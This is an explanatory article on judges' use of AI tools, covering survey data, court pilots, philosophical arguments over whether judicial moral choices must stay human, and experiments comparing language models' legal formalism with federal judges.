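# AI assistance for judges: the limits of machine legal reasoning and the judge's moral responsibility

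## What do judges use AI for, and what does "human-first" mean?

AI assistance for judges is the use of software, today mostly language models, to help decide court cases. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to a request. Judges use these programs to search case law, summarise the parties' filings and, less often, draft orders. Six judges in Los Angeles are trying out a product built for courts. South Korea's Supreme Court is developing its own model for sentencing, at a cost of more than $7 million according to *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026).

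Nearly all court leaders and vendors give the assurance that the software in these projects assists the judge, who still decides the case. The general name for this arrangement is "human-first assistance", and it covers two rather different promises. Knowing what a judge does in a case, and how much of that work a tool can do, helps to distinguish them.

### The steps of judging and the scale of AI help

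Suppose a shopper slips on a wet supermarket floor and sues, and a judge hears the case without a jury. The judge has to find the facts, such as when the spill happened, when staff last checked the aisle, and which witness to believe. The judge also has to find the statutes and earlier judgments that govern this sort of claim, and apply them. Applying the law is sometimes almost mechanical. If the shopper had two years to sue and waited three, the claim fails. Lawyers call that kind of provision a rule, because it fixes the result once the judge has found the stated facts. But the shop's duty to take "reasonable care" is a standard, and the judge can't determine whether an inspection every forty minutes was reasonable just by finding more facts about the floor. The law leaves that choice to the judge. Finally, the judge gives reasons for the decision, which the losing side can read and challenge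 on appeal.

Solum (2026), *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication*, reproduces an abstract in which the legal scholar Eric Alston and William Lehr of MIT name three kinds of case where the law leaves a choice. Novelty arises when social or technological change produces facts that the law's makers never foresaw. Imprecision arises when, as in the supermarket example, everyone agrees on the facts but the legal standard doesn't settle which side of the line they fall on. Incommensurability arises when the judge must weigh things that share no common measure, such as one person's privacy and another's freedom to publish. Alston and Lehr hold that computation cannot replace judgement in such cases, because the underlying values are in dispute and keep shifting.

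In practice, judges move back and forth between the steps. After reading the precedents, a judge returns to the transcript to look for the facts that the precedents make important, so a list of "the facts" already reflects some view of the law.

Software can take on more or less of this work. It can search, for instance for judgments about wet floors or for the page where the store manager describes the inspections, and summarise what it finds. It can draft anything from a letter to a full ruling. It can also recommend an outcome, or even decide the case with no person involved. Few judges argue for letting software decide, but the Bulgarian news report *AI искове, AI съдия* quotes Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, as suggesting that low-value civil disputes might eventually go to some form of automated determination, especially where the parties agree to it.

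Draft rulings fall in the middle of the scale and are hard to classify. A draft has to favor one side, so it is clerical help only if the judge has already told the tool who wins. Otherwise, it is a recommendation with reasons attached.

### How a language model answers a legal question

A language model on its own does not look anything up. When asked a question, it builds an answer piece by piece from the words most likely to come next, given the text it was trained on, so it may name a case that does not exist. Most legal products therefore use retrieval-augmented generation. The system first searches a defined set of documents, such as a database of judgments or the record of one trial, for the passages that best match the user's question. It then gives the question and those passages to the language model, which writes its answer from them. *Judging AI* (Rodriguez, 2025) calls the result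 an "open-book" answer.

Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas, tested AI on the record of a case he had presided over, a challenge to a Texas election law. The trial had about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. His chambers loaded the record, the briefs and his earlier orders into a search product named Merlin and asked for a summary of how curbside voting works. Within seconds, Merlin produced a summary that drew on several witnesses and linked each statement to the transcript. An intern also wrote one by hand, using one witness's testimony from one day. Rodriguez thought the intern's summary was more focused and better suited to pasting into an opinion. He used Merlin's as a starting point for exploring the evidence.

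The method's weak point is that the model can only use what the search retrieves. When Rodriguez asked Merlin for findings and legal conclusions on a single claim, about a restriction on paid canvassing near mail-in ballots, it produced twelve pages, of which two or three were relevant. It also applied strict scrutiny, a very demanding test for laws that restrict speech, as Rodriguez himself had done. But Merlin had no access to a legal database, and he suspected that it applied strict scrutiny simply because the plaintiffs, who favoured that test, had filed more briefs than the defendants. A reader could not tell from a correct answer that it had been reached this way.

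A second, much longer prompt worked better. This time Rodriguez asked only for facts, named the parties and listed the topics, and the ten-page response impressed him. He admits that he built some of his own judgements into the prompt. One item asked for conclusions showing how the law "has limited" the plaintiffs' speech, which presupposes that it had. This did no harm, because he ran the tests after his chambers had published the real findings. If an undecided judge had used the same wording, the tool would have looked for evidence supporting one side.

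Newer systems, called agents, plan and run their own searches, so users see less of how the material is selected. Ho and Martin gave one a federal rulemaking file with 88,800 public comments and asked which objections the agency had failed to answer. In 18 minutes, it read more than 500,000 words of comments and wrote a memorandum with checkable citations. They had to go through its steps to notice that it had kept only the top ten results of each search. It could have missed an objection that a single environmental group had raised, and a judge reading only the memorandum could not have known.

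### How many judges use it, and for what

The best figures come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a survey of US federal judges by researchers at Northwestern University. In December 2025, they e-mailed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 serving bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges and received 112 replies. Of the respondents, 61.6% had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their work, but only 5.4% used one daily and another 17% weekly, according to the legal-technology news site LawNext. The most popular tool was the AI search in Westlaw, a legal research service that lawyers and judges already used, followed by ChatGPT.

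The 110 judges who reported on particular tasks could tick more than one. Their answers fall on the scale of AI help as follows.

| Degree of help | Task in the questionnaire | Share of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Conduct legal research | 30.0% |
| Search | Review documents, including asking questions about them | 15.5% |
| Summarise | Summarise text or audio | 7.3% |
| Summarise | Prepare case timelines | 5.5% |
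| Draft | Draft documents not filed in cases, such as letters | 7.3% |
| Draft | Edit documents filed in cases, such as orders | 2.7% |
| Draft | Draft documents filed in cases | 1.8% |
| Recommend | Inform decisions | 4.5% |
| Decide | Make decisions | 1.8% |

The number of judges who use AI falls quickly as tasks move from search towards decision. The bottom row represents two judges, and because the questionnaire didn't explain "make decisions", they may have meant anything from scheduling to rulings.

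In the same question, 51% ticked "I don't use AI in my work", although only 38.4% had said "never" for every listed tool. The gap comes from fifteen judges who said they didn't use AI after reporting that they used some of the tools rarely, monthly or weekly. Jaitley and colleagues attribute this to oversight or to how seldom these judges use the tools. Some judges may also think of using an AI feature inside Westlaw as just using Westlaw.

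The response rate, 22.3%, matters more than any of this. LawNext reports a margin of error of about nine percentage points, which would put the share of judges who have ever used AI between roughly 53% and 71%. But that margin covers only random sampling error and assumes that the 390 judges who didn't reply resemble the 112 who did. Judges keen on AI may have been more likely to reply, or users may have preferred to keep quiet. The share among all the judges sampled would be 14% if none of those who didn't reply had ever used AI, and 91% if all of them had. Neither extreme is believable, but the survey alone can't establish where between them the true share lies. Only six appeals judges replied, too few to draw conclusions about that group. Still, reported use falls so steeply from research to drafting rulings that the gap would probably remain even if the sample were fairly skewed, unless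 judges were reluctant to admit the more sensitive uses.

Judges reported more AI use by their staff than by themselves (39.8% versus 30.0% for legal research), and a few said they did not know what their staff did. A third permitted AI in chambers (the judge's office, including law clerks and interns), a fifth formally banned it, and about a quarter had no official policy. One judge who permits it for research added that "we specifically do not allow AI to reason or write for us".

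### A judge in Texas and a pilot in Los Angeles

Rodriguez, who co-authored the survey, is among the heavier users. Wu describes Rodriguez's routine in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, a Washington Post report from the spring of 2026. He usually starts preparing for a hearing by uploading the filings to an AI tool, which produces a timeline of the case and a list of the parties' claims. He says this work would take a law clerk between half an hour and an hour. He may then ask for questions to put to a lawyer, or for the weak points in the plaintiff's argument. For a motion for summary judgment, which asks the court to resolve a case before trial, he would upload all the evidence and, in an age discrimination case, ask the tool to pick out statements that appear discriminatory. In fields of law he knows well, he sometimes has AI draft the ruling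 after he has reached his judgment.

That last habit is new, since a year earlier Rodriguez wrote that he did not, and for the time being would not, use generative AI to draft orders for filing. In the same article he argued against letting such tools replace a judge's own decision-making, partly because of anchoring, the tendency for the first answer a person sees to influence their later judgement.

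The Los Angeles pilot gives similar tools to judges who did not seek them out. In February 2026 the county's Superior Court, the largest trial court in the United States, gave six civil judges and their research attorneys access to Learned Hand, a product that combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The contract runs into early 2027. It costs about $314,000, according to public records cited in CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026). The tool researches points of law, summarises motions and drafts tentative rulings, the provisional decisions that California judges often issue before a hearing. It can imitate a judge's writing style from samples, and it links its statements to their sources. The company says it tests for bias and accuracy, but it has published no results. Clio, a larger legal-technology firm, has since bought the company, according to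 Law360's *Legal AI Co. Clio Acquires Judiciary-Focused Learned Hand*.

How the judges are using the tool is less clear. Court officials told the Los Angeles Times that judges must review and edit a draft before adopting it as a tentative ruling (*AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*, 2026). Two months later, a court spokesperson told CalMatters that the tool is being tested on motions that judges have already decided, though the contract allows testing on live cases. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because a motion that a judge has already decided needs no tentative ruling. If the second account is right, the court can learn something from the pilot about the tool's accuracy, but little about how a draft affects a judge who hasn't yet decided.

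### The last word and the first thought

In its weaker sense, which officials and vendors generally use, "human-first" means that the judge has the last word. Shlomo Klapper, the founder of Learned Hand, says in the company's announcement that "Judges make the final decisions", and the court's executive officer, David Slayton, says there that generative AI will not make judicial decisions. D Y Chandrachud, a former Chief Justice of India, has five tests for AI in courts, and the first is that a human being decides and signs, as reported in Business Standard's *AI can do boring work, decisions must belong to judges*. His reason is accountability, since a judge has taken an oath, gives reasons and answers for them on appeal.

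In the stricter sense, the judge forms a view before seeing the AI's output. A judge who opens a finished draft, finds nothing wrong with it and signs has kept the final say without doing this. Lord Sales warns that the more reliable the software becomes, the more easily the human in the loop turns into a rubber stamp. A Los Angeles judge outside the pilot told the Los Angeles Times that even a draft that a judge rejects becomes her reference point. How strong that effect is, and whether deciding first prevents it, are empirical questions. The pilot requires judges to review and edit drafts, which gives them the final say but doesn't make them decide first. Samantha Jessner, one of the judges testing the tool, told Wu that she decides before asking for a draft.

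Rodriguez's routine is human-first in the stricter sense at one step but not at others. He decides before he has AI draft a ruling. But when he opens a new case, he reads the AI's chronology before he has formed a view of the facts, and he may see its questions before he has worked out what troubles him about the argument. These are modest forms of help, but they involve the substance of the case. Asking which statements "appear discriminatory", for example, requires the tool to apply a legal concept to the evidence. AI-written hearing questions also have a slant. When Ho and Martin had a model write some for an appeals panel, it divided them among the issues in proportion to the space each took up in the briefs, whereas judges often use a hearing to press the parties on what they avoided.

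Rodriguez could fairly answer that he was never first at this step. Before AI, a law clerk wrote the chronology, and the parties' briefs framed the case before he or the clerk worked on it. Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles district attorney and a critic of AI-written rulings, concedes that a clerk's tentative view also greatly influences the outcome when the judge hears it before forming one. So at the early steps the software mostly replaces the clerk. A judge can ask a clerk what she left out and why, but has to go through an agent's search steps to find out what it left out, as Ho and Martin did. To think first about the facts as well, Rodriguez would have to read the filings before asking for the timeline, which would remove much of the reason to ask for it.

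## Which parts of judging are moral choices, and must a person make them?

Baroness Carr, the Lady Chief Justice of England and Wales, told a House of Lords committee that AI should be "doing the laundry so that judges can do the art", according to Legal Cheek's *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions* (2026). Dividing the work this way depends on being able to distinguish routine tasks from those judges should do themselves, preferably before AI is used.

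### Where the choices lie

Applying the standard of reasonable care is the clearest example of a moral choice in judging. Whether a supermarket that inspects its floor every forty minutes has done enough depends on how much risk shoppers should bear to keep the shop's costs down. Precedent helps only partly. Suppose one court had earlier held a shop liable after a forty-minute gap between inspections, and another had excused a fifty-minute gap on a busy Saturday. The new case resembles both, so the judge must decide which similarities matter, and that depends on the purpose of the duty of care.

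Sentencing gives the judge more discretion. The law usually sets a range, and within it the judge decides how much weight to give punishment, deterrence, public protection and mercy for this offender. Some courts give judges a computer-generated risk score, but the score is a probability, and someone has to decide whether, say, a 35% chance of reoffending counts as "high risk". Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on these tools, call this a normative question rather than an empirical one. Lowering the threshold identifies more of the people who will reoffend, but it also labels more people dangerous who would not. A vendor that sets the threshold makes part of the moral choice for the judge.

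Deciding which witness to believe seems different, because the store manager either checked the aisle at noon or didn't. The moral part is smaller and lies in how the judge handles doubt, including who should suffer if the judge is wrong and how much patience a nervous or inarticulate witness deserves. The burden of proof settles only some of these questions.

Finally, a judge may have to decide whether to relieve someone from a harsh rule. Suppose the shopper who missed her two-year deadline had spent most of those two years in hospital. Many legal systems let judges extend time in some circumstances, and where the statute doesn't address extensions, the judge still has to decide whether to read it generously. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* uses the word "conscience" for the capacity to "recognize when a mechanically correct outcome is nonetheless unacceptable".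 According to the article, conscience rarely comes into most cases, but a case that looks routine can suddenly call for it. This makes it hard to tell in advance which cases will need a moral choice. A court that sent every late claim to software because it considered time limits mechanical would send the hospital patient's claim too.

### What twelve UK judges would keep for themselves

In 2025, Solovey, Flanagan and Chen held three one-hour focus groups with twelve serving UK judges: five from the Supreme Court, five from the High Court, one from the Court of Appeal and one from the County Court. Their paper, *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, reports the discussions without attributing quotations to particular judges.

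On harsh results, the judges' views were close to the magazine's. One said that when logic leads to a result that looks wrong, "something's gone badly wrong", and the judge's job is then to find a practical, humane way out. Judges in the groups felt that AI could not do this. They were firmest about decisions to send people to prison or take children from their families. One judge imagined society concluding that a human must make such decisions as a matter of principle: "It doesn't matter whether the AI would do it better." The groups were also aware that fifteen years of automated decisions elsewhere might change what society accepts.

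Participants' views on using AI for fact-finding depended on the court. In a trial court, the facts may depend on who is telling the truth, and a judge who mostly hears such cases put finding them "very much on the human side of the boundary". On appeal, the trial judge has already found the facts, and another participant called setting them out "extremely tedious" and would happily let AI do it. The Supreme Court justices mostly insisted on writing their own judgments. They also valued their discussions before and after a hearing, which one justice said "a room of robots" could not replace.

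Several judges could imagine AI resolving small claims, such as a £500 dispute over a used car. One thought human involvement in most minor sentencing was harmful because it lets each judge's preferences affect the result. Another was "absolutely certain" that AI could save a tenth of the judge's time by reading the paperwork and suggesting "what the right answer is". That judge was probably thinking of simple applications. Even so, the judge would receive a recommendation before forming a view, although the group regarded evaluative judgement as something they could not delegate.

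Twelve judges are too few to represent the profession, and these were mostly senior. Only one sat in the County Court, where small claims are heard, so most of those who discussed automating such claims do not try them. They also tended to decide what could be automated by how much was at stake for the parties, which is a poor guide to where the moral choices are. A £500 dispute over a car may depend on whether the car was of "satisfactory quality" for its age and price, and that is as much a standard as reasonable care. The argument for automating the dispute is that a mistake would cost little, but the software would still be making a moral choice in the judge's place.

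### Choosing an answer or finding one

Legal philosophers have long disputed whether "choice" is the right word. H. L. A. Hart, an Oxford legal philosopher, argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general words have a clear core and an uncertain edge. A by-law that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers a car, but it may be unclear whether it covers a child's electric scooter. Hart thought that existing law supplies no answer at the edge, so the judge has to make one, much as a legislator would, though on a small scale and giving reasons.

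Ronald Dworkin denied that the law runs out in this way. He held that it contains principles as well as rules. His best-known example is *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case in which a young man had murdered his grandfather to inherit under his will. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused him the inheritance on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. In Dworkin's view, a judge in a hard case looks for the answer that fits past decisions and shows them in their best moral light. He thought there was nearly always a right answer, even if lawyers never agreed on what it was.

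On Dworkin's view, the answer is there to be found, so a more powerful reasoner might find it more often. His own ideal judge, Hercules, has superhuman learning and patience. But finding the answer means working out which reading of the law is morally best, so a program would need moral competence as well as the ability to retrieve the right cases. A machine might conceivably acquire that competence. On Hart's view, greater accuracy can't justify handing over the choice, because at the edge of a rule there is no existing answer to be accurate about. The judge makes a small piece of law for other people, which takes authority, and somebody would have to confer that authority on a machine.

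One of the UK judges raised a different worry, that AI works "on a sort of predictive basis" and so isn't reasoning. Solovey and colleagues connect this with Hart's reply to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who had described law as prophecies of what courts will do. Hart answered that law must also guide people who want to obey it but are unsure what it requires. A judge is in much the same position, because she can't settle a case by predicting her own ruling. This is a good objection to software that only predicts outcomes, but it applies less clearly to language models. They learned by predicting words, but that alone doesn't determine how good their legal arguments are, so it matters how they perform in tests such as Posner and Saran's, which repeated on a model an experiment first run on judges.

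Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, would leave judges with nothing to choose. He addresses textualists, who want judges to apply the words of a statute and leave policy to the legislature. He imagines a country, founded in 2030, where human legislators write the laws and a state-run model named Judge.AI applies them to the facts and can give advisory opinions in advance. Kieffaber argues that if machines read texts better than judges do, a textualist has to welcome them. But this works only as far as the text decides the case. When a statute requires "reasonable care", whoever applies it, person or machine, has to evaluate what counts as reasonable. The legislators could avoid such words and instead require, for example, an inspection every thirty minutes, but they would then get more of the harsh results that made relief necessary.

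### Why it might have to be a person

Even if a program reasoned well about all this, there might be something wrong with letting it decide. Judges and philosophers have offered several accounts of why.

One reason to have a human judge is answerability. Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment in 2023. "I'm taking full personal responsibility for what I put in my judgment", he said, as Legal Cheek reports. A sceptic can reply that this responsibility has little practical effect. In most common-law countries a litigant can't sue a judge for getting the case wrong but can only appeal, and an appeal court could overturn a program's ruling just as easily. But an appeal only corrects the result. Answerability also means that a particular person made the choice, could have made a different one and can be asked why. Birss also said that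 he already knew the answer to the task he gave ChatGPT. That knowledge let him vouch for the text. A judge who signs without knowing the answer takes the blame for a choice she didn't make. So if answerability is a good reason to have a human judge, it is also a reason to want that judge to do more than sign the ruling.

Another account starts from the reasons a court owes the losing side. One judge in the focus groups spoke of the catharsis of a trial, after which the loser can say, "I had a fair hearing. I understand why I lost." But software can write reasons too. In an experiment with 4,250 participants and three kinds of public decision, Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap*, found that giving reasons makes decisions seem fairer. If people wanted only an explanation, it wouldn't matter whether a person or software wrote it.

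The best answer seems to be that a judge who gives a reason also commits herself to it. A judge who tells one shop that forty minutes was too long must tell the next shop the same thing or explain the difference, and a lawyer can press her on it in open court. Developers could make a program consistent too, but the commitment would then be theirs, and they are not in the courtroom. Human judges do sometimes decide by instinct and find the reasons afterwards, which weakens the contrast with a program. A judge who adopts a drafted explanation has also not necessarily made its reasons her own.

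Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, in "Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment" (2019), put forward a third idea, that those who judge should be open to judgment. A judge who sentences a dangerous driver also drives, and could one day be tried for the same offence. This argument has the advantage of not depending on machines being bad at the job, since even a flawless program cannot go to prison. It also differs from the more familiar appeal to empathy, which Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court justice, makes in Irish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. Even a judge who lacks empathy is subject to the law she applies, unlike a program that imitates empathy.

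Role-reversibility is a weaker bond between judge and party than the phrase suggests. A judge with a good salary is unlikely ever to face eviction or a charge of benefit fraud, and no judge will again be a child whom a court may take into care. Defenders can reply that being subject to the law is what counts, however remote the prospect of such a case. That does create a real bond, but it has little to do with a dispute between two companies over the price of some shares. The argument is strongest in criminal cases, where the UK judges were also least willing to give way to AI.

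The remaining argument, about the dignity of the judge's office, most needs clarifying. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary* (2026), Tamez and Symons separate the dignity every human being has, which technology can't reduce, from the standing that attaches to a role. In their example, a stranger spits near the feet of an appellate judge without knowing who she is. He has insulted her as a person but did not affect her standing as a judge. That standing depends on her conduct, on public recognition and on what judges do, above all weighing knowledge claims and giving reasons. AI could reduce it if judges stopped thinking critically or relied on systems they could not explain.

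Standing of this kind can't settle whether a machine may judge, because it depends on social arrangements that could change. Tamez and Symons allow that it might sometimes be good for a role to lose some of its dignity. An argument from the office can also look self-serving when judges make it. One focus-group participant worried that nobody would take a pay cut to become a High Court judge if AI made the work "horrible to do", which is a sensible point about recruitment but gives a litigant no reason to prefer a human. The litigant's own dignity is a better basis for the argument. Tamez and Symons accept that people can't diminish a person's intrinsic dignity but can fail to honour it. Some would say that a state fails to honour it when it imprisons someone whose case no human has considered. This argument is close to the ones about answerability and reasons.

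### The case for machines

People who favour machine judges usually start with the faults of human ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges have information a risk-scoring tool lacks, such as an expression of remorse, but are also influenced by fatigue and by a defendant's demeanour, which may tell them very little. Some judges may read character well and others may act on prejudice, but a tool at least applies the same formula to everyone.

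Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that comparisons of judges' and algorithms' predictions give mixed results. They cite a review of six tools used before trial, which scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. These tools are mostly simple statistical formulas rather than language models, so their scores are weak evidence of what newer systems can do. But language models trained on past judgments inherit, and sometimes amplify, the biases in those judgments, according to *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem*.

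The best reply in defense of using machines is that bias is easier to test in software. A court can run the same file a thousand times with only the defendant's name changed, which it can't do with a judge. One of the UK judges made a related point about confirmation bias, that a person searching through documents already has an answer in mind, whereas "The AI doesn't know what you think the answer is." That is true only if the user's question doesn't reveal the expected answer, and Judge Rodriguez's request for evidence of how a law "has limited" speech shows how easily it can.

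Consistency also has limits, because software that gave the same answer every time would not resolve disagreements about values. It is a defect if two judges give different sentences for the same burglary because one of them is tired, but a Supreme Court that divides three to two on a difficult point of law may be divided over values. The focus groups saw having several judges as a strength for this reason, and one participant doubted that anyone could ever show an AI's answer to be better than a divided court's.

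Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, proposes in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) that human judges and software compete at writing opinions. A panel of people would evaluate the entries, in what Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018) calls a legal version of the Turing test. Volokh argues that we should in principle accept the software as a judge if it regularly wins and its operators can protect it from hacking, even though no human judgement lies behind its opinions. He thus avoids the question of what goes on inside the judge. In a lecture, he asked why anyone should prefer judges "who are proven to produce a worse work product".

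A persuasive opinion can be wrong. In a hard case a good writer can produce a convincing opinion for either side, so a contest might reward advocacy more than judgement. Volokh could fairly answer that we have no better test for human judges, since we can't observe their reasoning directly either and judge their work largely by what they write. His argument is strong against anyone who says that machines can't judge because they don't really think. It doesn't answer the arguments from answerability or role-reversibility, because those aren't about the quality of the opinion. Someone can accept that the machine writes better opinions and still want a person to answer for a prison sentence.

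Sir Geoffrey Vos, who as Master of the Rolls has headed civil justice in England and Wales, considers what the public will accept. In 2023 he thought that AI might take some very minor decisions, always with an appeal to a human judge, but that people were unlikely ever to accept machine decisions about the welfare of children (Legal Cheek, *'Robo judges' could make legal rulings, says Master of the Rolls*, 2023). In an April 2026 lecture, *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, he called it inevitable that machines would inform or direct routine decisions, and said that younger people do not share older lawyers' hostility to the idea. Parties would at first have to agree to it, but he expected their agreement to become automatic once they saw the savings in time and money.

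Vos (2026) made his fullest statement in Sydney that August, in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*. He predicts that litigants will trust machine decisions once these prove at least as reliable as human ones. He points to eBay, which he says decides 60 million disputes a year, 90% of them without human intervention. He expects courts to start with fairly mechanical tasks, such as assessing damages for injuries or valuing shares.

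Yet Vos thinks that people have a right to a human decision, and that they should lose it only by freely given and fully informed consent. Government may use AI to calculate a pension, but a court is the citizen's last chance to challenge the result. Consent is a reasonable safeguard between two companies. It is less convincing for a tenant who can have a free machine decision in minutes or wait two years for a judge, because the tenant may agree mainly to avoid the wait rather than out of trust in the machine.

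Vos thinks a harder problem is deciding where assistance ends and machine decision-making begins. Software can advise much faster than a judge can check the advice. If a judge has 1,000 decisions to approve, he says, pressure of time and money will lead the judge to approve whatever the machine recommends.

### What the public accepts

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) tested part of his prediction in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, which addressed the objection that a "day in court" means a hearing before another human being. People rated human judges as slightly fairer, at 4.4 on a seven-point scale against just under 4 for AI judges, according to the technology news site Innovation Origins. An AI procedure that included a hearing and an understandable decision scored as well as a human procedure with neither.

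A later study added the arrangement that courts actually propose, in which a human consults an algorithm's recommendation and keeps the final say. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 7,651 participants, who evaluated decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration made by a human, an algorithm, or a human advised by an algorithm. According to an earlier seminar notice, NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, the researchers assigned participants to these versions at random and also varied whether the judge's review was thorough or brief.

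Participants again rated the algorithm alone as less fair. Adding a human reviewer removed the gap, even when the review was minimal. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Perhaps a human reviewer reassures only people who already trust human judges. If so, a court that looked only at average ratings would overlook the people with the most reason to doubt it.

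If, as the experiment found, people consider a judge's brief review of a recommendation about as fair as an all-human decision, their approval doesn't show whether the judge really decided the case. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. The problem is probably worse outside the experiment, because litigants who receive a signed ruling, unlike the participants, usually don't learn how closely the judge reviewed the recommendation.

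Public acceptance still matters because people are more willing to obey courts they regard as fair. But even if Vos's prediction came true, and the public was content and every ruling carried a judge's name, the judge's part in the decisions could shrink to almost nothing. His safeguard would not prevent this, because it requires consent only when a machine makes the decision. If a judge routinely approved recommendations without reading them, litigants would receive a machine's decisions without being asked for their consent.

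## How does a language model's legal reasoning differ from a judge's?

A judge who approves a machine's recommendations without reading them adopts the machine's way of deciding cases, so it matters how that differs from the judge's own. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, an appeal that US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They later gave its successor, GPT-5, a different case that judges had also decided. Both times the model followed the written law more closely than the judges did, but it is hard to say whether that makes it better or worse at judging.

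### A war crimes appeal

The appeal comes from Spamann and Klöhn's *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016). They adapted a real case from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and gave federal judges 55 minutes to decide it. The briefs addressed one easily understood point of law, and each judge had to uphold or overturn the lower court's decision.

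Spamann and Klöhn gave each judge one of four versions of a case (a 2 × 2 design). The file portrayed the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically, and an earlier decision either supported the lower court's ruling or went against it. The defendant's character was irrelevant to the legal question, so if it changed the votes, the judges were not deciding on the law alone.

The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the rate at which they upheld the lower court differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's character. The sample was small, with 32 judges according to Spamann and Klöhn and 31 according to Posner and Saran. Only about sixteen judges saw each defendant,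 so a few different votes would have changed the gap a good deal.

Unlike the judges, GPT-4o was strongly affected by the precedent and not by sympathy. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran call the model a formalist, meaning that it decides only by the text of rules and precedents, without regard to sympathy or consequences.

Posner and Saran then tried to prompt GPT-4o to judge as the judges did. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a blog post that the model Claude drafted from their paper and they lightly edited, describes some of the attempts. They asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they told it to take sympathy into account. Its responses acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

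The post concludes that formalism is embedded in the model's architecture, but a few failed prompts on one model can't establish that. Posner and Saran later suggested two less drastic explanations. Models learn from judicial opinions and textbooks that present judges as following the law rather than making it, and developers may also have trained them to respect the rule of law. In a 2026 lecture, Posner called what the models learn the "official story" of law, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. The original experiment fits the first explanation rather well. If judges leave the defendant's character out of their reasons, a model trained on those reasons has little chance to learn that it affected their decisions.

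Spamann and Klöhn describe the precedent as weak, and a good lawyer gives a weak precedent little weight. GPT-4o's strong response to it might therefore reflect a misreading of how much the precedent was worth rather than closer adherence to the law. An experiment needs a case with a known answer to distinguish between these explanations.

### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide an ordinary car accident case. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and both parties lived in the other state. The judges had to choose which state's law applied, and that choice could cap the damages.

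Each judge acted as a judge in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming courts follow a rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota courts follow a standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both parties lived. They also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic, which made eight versions in all.

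Posner and Saran gave these materials to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Their paper, *Silicon Formalism*, reports that GPT-5 followed the law in 100% of cases, while the judges followed it in 52%. Posner and Saran also tested other models, whose scores appear in *AI jako soudce*, an article about the paper in the Czech trade magazine Computertrends.

| Who decided | Share of decisions that followed the law |
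|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

Not all language models are perfectly formalist. GPT-4.1 did no better than chance. But within both Google's and OpenAI's lines, the newer model scored higher, and the two highest-scoring models made no errors.

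According to the French technology report *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, GPT-5 was as reliable under South Dakota's standard as under Wyoming's rule. The judges matched it in only two of the eight versions, both in Wyoming. They followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant, with seven or eight judges per version.

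In the second experiment, sympathy had no significant effect on GPT-5 or on the judges. In the first, the judges differed from the model because sympathy influenced them. Perhaps a war crimes defendant stirs stronger feelings than a motorist. But in these two experiments, the evidence that judges respond to sympathy and not to precedent comes from only about thirty people and one case.

### Did the judges err, or see something?

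According to a Washington Post comment, reproduced in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, the findings show either the "manifest fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom". Posner and Saran lean towards wisdom, writing in *Judge AI* that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because people can depart from a rule when following it would turn out badly. They have in mind cases like the late claim of the shopper who spent two years in hospital.

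The accident experiment gives this reading some support. Klerman and Spamann were surprised to find that many judges gave full compensation even where the law seemed to cap it. A judge who thinks an injured person should recover her whole loss might well stretch a phrase like "most significant relationship" to reach that result. A standard arguably invites judges to do this, and Posner and Saran concede that some of what they count as departures may be legitimate discretion.

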